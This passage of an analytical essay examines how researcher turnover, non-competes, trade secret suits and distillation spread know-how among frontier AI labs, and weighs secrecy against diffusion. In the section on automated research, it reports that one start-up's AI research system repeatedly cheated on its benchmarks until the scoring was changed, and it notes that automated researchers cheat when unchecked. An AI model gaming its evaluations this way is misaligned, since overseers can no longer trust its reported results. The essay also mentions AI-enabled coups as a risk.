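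That is hard to reconcile with the idea that movement keeps the labs level. Kahn wrote that by June 2026 Google's models often ranked outside the top five on leaderboards. The departures might have contributed to this, or they might equally have resulted from it. DeepMind staff told Nolan that frustration over Google's position in the AI race was one reason people were leaving. When researchers prefer to join the leading lab, they bring it their know-how.

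A company could even hire people to keep their know-how from spreading. Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian argue in a working paper that large firms sometimes retain leading AI researchers so that rivals can't hire them. Truth on the Market's *Gotta Catch 'Em All?* objects that the data show only that one group of software firms kept more skilled staff after the Supreme Court weakened their patents. The objection is a good one, because the paper's conclusions that researchers sit idle and discoveries are lost come from its model's assumptions. Some hiring may still slow the spread of know-how.

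### What a few months are worth

A rough calculation shows why labs pay so much for people who know recent methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, meaning that as methods improve, a lab needs about a sixth as much computing power each year to reach the same result. At that rate, a lab whose methods are *t* years behind the leader's needs about 6^*t* times the leader's computing power to match it.

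| Lag in methods | Computing power needed if all progress is secret | If half of it is public |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 months | 6 times | 2.4 times |

Suppose the leading lab spends $100 million (an invented figure) on a training run. A lab 12 months behind would have to spend $600 million to train an equally good model, and a lab 6 months behind would have to spend about $245 million. If the first of these labs hired researchers who cut its lag to 6 months, it would save about $355 million on that run alone. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) mentions reports that Meta offered leading researchers between $200 million and $500 million. Those offers look less strange compared with that saving, although hiring one person will seldom shorten a lab's lag by six months.

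The middle column is close to a worst case because it leaves out all of the leader's recent improvements, when in fact the lagging lab can read about many of them. The right-hand column is based on the assumption that published methods supply a factor of about 2.4 a year and secret ones another 2.4, which multiply to about six. Nobody outside the labs knows the true split. Both columns are also based on the assumptions that the gains are the same for models of every size and that more computing power can always make up for worse methods. Where it can't, as with a technique that produces a new ability, the table understates the effect of the lag.

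By the same arithmetic, if a non-compete delays a researcher for a year, they could arrive with methods that need six times the leader's computing power. *OpenAI Strikes Back* describes a scenario without California's ban in which OpenAI could have used non-competes to bind its core team for five years, and Anthropic might never have existed. Few non-competes last that long, so Anthropic would more likely have started later, which would still be a serious handicap in this field.

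### Does movement explain why the labs stay close?

Wang and colleagues come closest to testing whether the argument holds for AI. They searched about 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 for AI workers and matched the results to 3,502 listed American companies. For each company, they measured the share of AI workers at the firms its AI hires came from. Companies that hired from firms with a larger share sold more than others with similar capital, materials and staff. The estimated contribution to productivity was about 0.5%, compared with 2–3% in earlier studies of IT workers, but there were about ten times as many IT workers as AI workers.

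Better companies may also be better at recruiting from such places. To address this, Wang and colleagues used the strength of non-compete enforcement in the states the workers came from. Enforcement affects who is free to move and, ideally, is otherwise unrelated to the hiring company's sales. The result was in the same direction, even when California's companies were excluded. But non-compete law applies to more than AI staff, so a company that recruits in a state with weak enforcement may also find it easier to hire good managers and salespeople there. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between enforcement and sales at companies that had hired no AI workers, which partly eases this concern.

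The bigger difficulty is that the study covers listed companies up to 2023, most of which use AI in some other business, rather than frontier labs. Higher sales at a retailer are weak evidence of whether two labs' models are equally good. The benefit also largely disappeared unless the hires came from firms with few layers of management.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, mapped moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The 10% of firms that took in the most AI workers received 73% of them in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. The group of most central firms stayed open to newcomers, though. In the United States, about 73% of these firms kept their place from one year to the next, compared with about 91% in the network of other workers. More central firms were also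 worth slightly more the following year. This doesn't prove that know-how moved, because a firm's value reflects investors' opinions, and a promising firm attracts both investors and researchers.

Labs could also have stayed close to one another in other ways, most obviously through publication. Shazeer and seven co-authors at Google described the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in a 2017 paper, and rivals could use it without hiring any of them. Publication has since become more restricted. In 2025 DeepMind reportedly began to hold back some strategically sensitive papers for six months, which should make the movement of researchers matter more. Zeki's researchers suspect that the tighter rules also made DeepMind less attractive to people who wanted to publish. If they are right, holding back papers contributed to staff leaving and taking their know-how with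 them.

Some companies release their models' weights, which anyone can study and build on, though the weights reveal little about the failed attempts behind the model. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, requires even less access. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* notes that labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and that Anthropic has called the technique "widely used and legitimate". OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms place restrictions on using distillation to build competing models.

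US officials and people familiar with Chinese developers disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese labs. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. According to a Reuters report that November, Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks as a standard technique. An unnamed US official said the US government considered it the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each side has a stake in its own account, and neither has published a measurement of distillation's effect.

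In June 2026, Kahn listed two Chinese companies, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, among the labs whose models had overtaken Google's. Both are far from the Bay Area's job market, so job changes within California can't explain most of their progress. People may still have brought them some know-how. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites research that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate studies in China, and argues that turnover carries knowledge between countries as well as firms. Even so, a lab seems able to get close to the frontier through other channels, without hiring many people from the leading labs.

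The American labs also have business ties. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes them as a tightly connected ecosystem in which companies invest in each other, buy each other's services and rent from the same cloud providers. A supplier that helps several labs with large training runs may pass on what it learns, even unintentionally. Researchers who have similar chips and educations and have read the same papers will also sometimes have the same idea within a few months of each other, which looks just like a leak to outsiders.

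To isolate the effect of researchers moving between labs, a study would need records of when each lab adopted each unpublished method and who had joined shortly before, which only the labs have. If labs that hired a method's developers adopted it sooner than labs that hired equally good people from elsewhere, movement would be the likely cause. A change in non-compete law would also help isolate the effect, as it did in Michigan, but most of the American frontier labs are in California, where the rule has not changed. A study could compare DeepMind's British staff, some of whom reportedly have non-competes, with its Californian staff, but no such study seems to exist.

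Researchers who change labs probably spread the parts of training that papers and distillation convey badly, such as how to rescue a failing run. Nobody has shown how much this explains why the labs are close in capability. More researchers move to Anthropic than leave it for rival labs, which suggests that movement could also help a leader widen its lead.

### What people will carry once AI does the research

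Researchers have this know-how because they ran the experiments. Several companies now want AI systems to run them instead. Jeff Dean, Google's longtime chief scientist, left in August 2026 to start a company whose approach is to "automate the experimental loop", in words quoted by Search Engine Roundtable. Weng reportedly works at OpenAI on AI that improves future AI.

Kahn describes an early result from the start-up Recursive Superintelligence, whose system proposed ways to improve AI training, designed and ran the experiments, and kept what worked. The system achieved the best results to date on three benchmarks, and on one of them it cut processing time by 18% across 235 tasks. All three benchmarks had clear goals and quick scoring. The system repeatedly found ways to cheat, so the company had to change how it measured success.

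The effect of automated research on the spread of know-how can only be inferred. If an AI system tries ten thousand variations overnight, the record of what failed is in a log that no person has read in full. A departing researcher cannot remember it all, and copying it would mean taking a company file. She also loses access to the system that did the work, which may be better than anything her new employer has. On this reasoning, know-how would become company property rather than something researchers take with them, and California's ban on non-competes would do less to spread it.

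But a hint that an approach works could become more valuable. Today, someone with only that hint may need months and a skilled team to reproduce the result. A rival with its own automated researchers might need only the hint. People who leave would also still know which questions are worth asking and how automated researchers cheat when nobody is checking. Their knowledge would be less detailed, but a rival could use it sooner if its systems were good enough to fill in the rest.

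Axios reports that some researchers think their knowledge will command a premium for only a short and shrinking time, and worry that automation will weaken their bargaining power. That gives them a reason to move now, so turnover could rise for a while even if each departing researcher eventually takes less valuable know-how to the next lab.

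## Ways to keep know-how secret, and the dispute over using them

California's legislature has strengthened the state's ban on non-competes since Gilson wrote, through two statutes that took effect at the start of 2024. Senate Bill 699 makes a non-compete void in California wherever the employee signed it, and lets employees sue an employer that tries to enforce one. Assembly Bill 1076 codified the *Edwards* decision and required employers to tell staff in writing that their existing non-competes were void. Under the old law, people may have obeyed clauses no court would uphold, and the notices should help with that.

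Courts in other states don't always defer to California law. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the Boston betting company DraftKings, moved to Los Angeles in 2024 to work for a competitor. A federal judge applied Massachusetts law and barred him from competing anywhere in the United States for a year, and an appeals court refused to make an exception for California. Decades earlier, Sickles, the Ferrofluidics manager, had also wrongly counted on California to free him from his non-compete.

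In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, issued a rule banning nearly all non-competes nationwide. It predicted that the ban would produce 17,000 to 29,000 extra patents a year. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside that August, before it took effect, ruling that the agency had no power to make it. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. By then Florida had passed a law allowing non-competes of up to four years for highly paid staff. Neither the FTC's attempt nor Florida's law changed much for the frontier labs in California.

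The labs can, however, hold their British staff to non-competes, because English courts enforce reasonable ones, much as Massachusetts courts do. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some staff in Britain to non-competes of six months, and some senior researchers to a full year, while continuing to pay them. Google responded that it used such terms selectively. The pay removes most of the hardship, but staff still have to wait, and a year is a long wait if methods improve sixfold in that time. DeepMind has still lost many people to Anthropic, so the clauses may postpone departures more than they prevent them, though the published figures do not separate London from California.

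The British government proposed a three-month cap on non-compete clauses in 2023 but did not legislate for it. In November 2025 it published a working paper with several options, including a cap and a complete ban.

### Trade secret suits, and the difference a file makes

Employers in California have to rely mainly on trade secret law, which Gilson thought barely slowed the spread of know-how. AI companies now seem to think trade secret suits are worth trying. In Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, attorneys attribute the suits to competition for engineers and weak intellectual property protection. Procopio attributes them to California's ban on non-competes, and reports that the state's courts see more trade secret litigation than any other state's. That count alone is weak evidence, because California also has the largest technology industry.

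xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025. It alleged that employees who left for OpenAI had taken confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that version in February 2026. The amended complaint focused on a presentation that Xuechen Li, a senior xAI engineer, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to xAI, OpenAI was behind in post-training techniques that Li understood, and wanted secrets connected with xAI's Grok 4 model.

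Lin dismissed the case with prejudice on 15 June 2026, so xAI cannot file it again. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have. She reasoned that asking candidates about their earlier work is routine, and that a different ruling could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

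Lin's ruling fits Gilson's point that an employer can seldom prove where an engineer's general skill ends and its secrets begin. But Lin ruled only on what xAI had alleged, and did not decide whether OpenAI had learned anything. The ruling also protects the hiring company more than the engineer who moves. xAI is suing Li separately. He contests the suit, and OpenAI says he never worked there. The risk of being sued might reasonably discourage an engineer from leaving.

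*Apple v. OpenAI*, which concerns consumer hardware rather than AI models, has gone better for the former employer so far, probably because it involves alleged copying. Apple sued OpenAI, its subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Tan, on 10 July 2026. Apple alleges that one of the two men kept a work laptop, got into Apple's network through an authentication bug and downloaded dozens of confidential files (DW). It also alleges that Alyssa Peng, who was still at Apple, kept telling Liu about confidential projects after he had left (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and both men deny Apple's claims.

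On 13 October, Judge Edward Davila ordered the defendants to hand over some evidence early. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) lists what he granted: device copies that the defendants had already made for the case, materials used to interview Apple candidates, and Liu's messages with Peng. He refused early access to all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries. He also put off every request for "Apple Originated Information", which he called "amorphous as currently defined".

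The next day the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple a preliminary injunction, and OpenAI agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues (Mendes, 2026, *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*). But Apple's spokesperson has since told CBS News that OpenAI "has already been ordered to stop". The judge may have turned the agreement into an order, but he has not decided whether anyone stole trade secrets. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) gives the trial date as 19 July 2027.

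Most of what Davila granted consists of records. Downloading a file leaves a log entry, and a message about it stays on a phone. But if an engineer remembers which metal finish peeled, there is nothing to copy from her laptop, and Apple would need to search OpenAI's own research for signs of her influence. Davila refused to allow that search for now. The interview materials fall between records and memory, since a written list of questions could show that OpenAI was asking for secrets, which xAI could not show.

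OpenAI's countersuit, filed on 27 November, suggests that the distinction between files and memory may protect departing employees less than it seems to. OpenAI accuses Apple of encouraging employees to use personal devices and accounts for work, then preventing an orderly separation when they leave. By OpenAI's account, almost anyone who leaves still has Apple files somewhere, and Apple can accuse them of theft. OpenAI also alleges that an employee who returned to Apple after six months had sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts. Apple denies the counterclaims and said in October that it had found no confidential OpenAI information.

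None of the reported orders stops anyone from working at OpenAI, which says that 400 people have joined it from Apple. By the time of the trial, Apple will have waited about a year, as long as the longest non-competes reported at DeepMind, while its former staff keep working for a competitor. Gilson's claim therefore still looks right for know-how that people remember, but trade secret law is more of a threat than he suggested to people who keep files, even by accident.

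### Keeping secrets from one's own staff

A lab can also limit how much each employee knows. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun restricting access to sensitive projects through what staff called "tents". People working on the o1 reasoning model had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. Procopio advises hiring companies to restrict USB drives and personal cloud storage, watch for unusual file transfers, and train managers not to ask recruits for a former employer's information.

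Secrecy inside a lab causes problems that secrecy between labs doesn't. A researcher who cannot see another team's results may repeat its failed experiments. When a training run goes wrong, the person who would recognise the problem may not have permission to look. Safety staff outside a project cannot check it. Barnett and Sichelman warned that firms without non-competes might divide up their work in this way. If this has happened, California's ban has made labs more open to one another but less open internally, which cancels part of the gain from job-hopping. No lab has published a measurement of how much internal secrecy has slowed its research.

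### The argument for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for much stricter secrecy in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He was mainly worried about China. He argued that algorithmic secrets, meaning the key technical advances behind more capable models, would soon matter more than a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. Anyone who stole them could use them in every later training run.

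Aschenbrenner's figures assume that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2 times, each year. Two years of secret methods are then equivalent to 10 times the computing power, and four years to 100 times. At the sixfold yearly rate estimated in 2025, the same advantages would take about 15 and 31 months to build up. He estimated that American export controls on chips raised China's computing costs perhaps threefold, which one year of leaked methods would cancel.

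He also thought that secrets had seemed less valuable than they were because, until a couple of years earlier, labs had published nearly everything, so any company with enough money could build a fairly good model. The leading labs had now stopped publishing, and they were running out of text to train on. A lab that solved this shortage, perhaps through reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), would have a method its rivals couldn't read about.

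The labs' security did not match this. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, and a Chinese company could offer any of them $100 million. Aschenbrenner believed labs could protect these secrets, because perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need the details of a given advance. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though an hour's conversation could destroy it. The comparison is of limited help because many of those firms are in New York or Chicago and hold departing staff to long paid non-competes, which a Californian lab cannot do.

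Aschenbrenner responds to the complaint that security slows research by arguing that a lab that accepts a 10% slowdown falls behind its competitors, so none volunteers, although the country would do better if they all did. Gilson also describes a collective action problem, but in his, each firm restricts the spread of know-how too much. They can both be right, because Gilson is concerned with what neighbouring firms gain when know-how gets out, while Aschenbrenner is concerned with what the country loses when it spreads beyond those firms.

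### What happened to the forecast

Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and public evidence doesn't show whether he was right. In the clearest known theft, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took files on the company's AI computing systems in 2022 and 2023 by pasting them into Apple's Notes app and saving them as PDFs. A jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which doesn't require stealing a lab's methods.

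The best Chinese models are now some months behind the American ones, whereas Aschenbrenner expected a gap of years if the secrets held. The secrets may have leaked, or Chinese labs may have been better at research than he assumed. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training reasoning models by reinforcement learning in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released o1, and nobody has shown that it stole the idea. But successful spying would stay hidden, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence against him.

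### Would secrecy buy time for safety?

A lead could also give a lab time to be careful. Aschenbrenner argued that a country one or two years ahead could spend, for example, six extra months on alignment research (making sure that AI systems do what people intend) at a critical moment, but a country one or two months ahead could not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued more generally in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that sharing methods may make the race so close that no lab can win while using safety measures that cause any delay. Spillovers between American labs would leave a cautious lab with less time for safety work, as leaks to China would.

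The argument is weak where it assumes that the leader will be cautious. A non-compete also protects a reckless lab's lead, and even a careful lab may use its lead to move further ahead. Where researchers mostly move towards the leading lab, restricting them could help the labs behind it. Defenders of secrecy can answer that a lead at least makes caution possible, while a lab in a close race may have to rush. That seems right, but it is a reason to pair secrecy with some obligation to use the extra time for safety.

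### The argument for letting know-how spread

People who favour diffusion are more afraid of what a leader could do with a long lead. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that exclusive access to powerful AI could help a small group seize control of a state. A lab can hardly keep a method to itself if its staff can leave at any time. Those who fear a dominant leader would therefore welcome turnover if, as Fleuret argued, it has kept any one provider from dominating.

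The spread of know-how between labs gives only limited protection against concentrated power, because nearly everyone outside a handful of companies in one region still lacks it. Each additional lab that can build a dangerous system might also misuse it. Governments could instead require outside audits, or require that several institutions have access to the strongest models, without making the training methods public.

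Safety know-how also spreads when people change jobs. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown worked on training models from human feedback at OpenAI before they helped found Anthropic. Bostrom thought openness about safety measures was probably good even if openness about other methods was not, which suggests that labs should publish their safety work and protect the rest. But the two overlap. Training from human feedback was partly a safety technique, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Safety papers also leave out tacit knowledge, just as pre-training papers do, so a lab that wants to learn how to notice a misbehaving model may still need to hire someone who has done it.

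Free movement also lets employees leave a lab they consider reckless. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*). David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. On 8 October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

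California's ban on non-competes has limited relevance to these cases. Bengio wanted people to leave the frontier labs altogether, which a non-compete doesn't prevent. Non-competes restrict people who want to build AI more carefully somewhere else, as Anthropic's founders did in 2021. For someone who wants to warn the public, restrictions on speech are the larger obstacle. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing shares they had already earned, a practice the company then abandoned.

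Resignations can also make things worse. The people who stay may be less worried about safety than those who leave, and if those who leave start a new lab, they add another competitor to the race. Defenders of secrecy can point to whistleblower protection as an alternative. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. Employees can make such reports without giving a rival anything. But the reports help only if the authorities act, whereas resignations immediately affect a lab that depends on scarce researchers.

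### Gilson's sum with everyone else included

In the ten-firm example, the firms together gain 60 from openness. The calculation excludes consumers and other outsiders, who would usually gain too, from better and cheaper products. For minicomputers, excluding them probably understated the case for openness.

AI may be different because openness could harm outsiders. If that harm is *H* and the benefit to outsiders is *B*, the overall gain from openness is 60 + *B* − *H*. If *B* is zero, openness lowers overall welfare once *H* exceeds 60, even though every firm in the district is still better off.

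Nobody has measured *H* for AI. The harm that people worry about most has never happened, so there is no record of how often it follows from a shorter lead. A tiny change in risk could also determine the result. If a catastrophe would do outsiders 1,000,000 of harm on the same scale, openness would cancel the firms' whole gain by raising the probability of catastrophe by 6 in 100,000, and would double the gain by lowering it by the same amount, perhaps by keeping power divided. No existing method can detect a change that small, and the two sides disagree even about its direction.

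Estimating *H* requires knowing how much a researcher's move shortens the leader's advantage, how much of that time the leader would have spent on safety, and how much safer the result would have been. The studies of non-competes and patents don't address any of these questions.

A ban on job changes also prevents only the harm that job changes cause. Suppose the spread of know-how by every route does 100 units of harm, and job changes between American labs account for 30 of those units but also bring a gain of 60 (all figures are invented). Banning those job changes would give up a gain of 60 to avoid a harm of 30. Spies could still copy files, and foreign companies could still distil models through ordinary customer accounts. If they can get the same methods in those ways, slowing American researchers' job changes would mostly hurt other American labs.

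Researchers' moves between labs would matter more if they made secrets easier to obtain by the other routes, for instance because each additional lab that has a secret is another place to steal it from. Aschenbrenner's list of measures against foreign governments includes "substantially reduced freedoms to leave", along with vetting, isolated data centres and monitoring. The other measures target spies directly, and a lab can adopt many of them while leaving its researchers free to change jobs.
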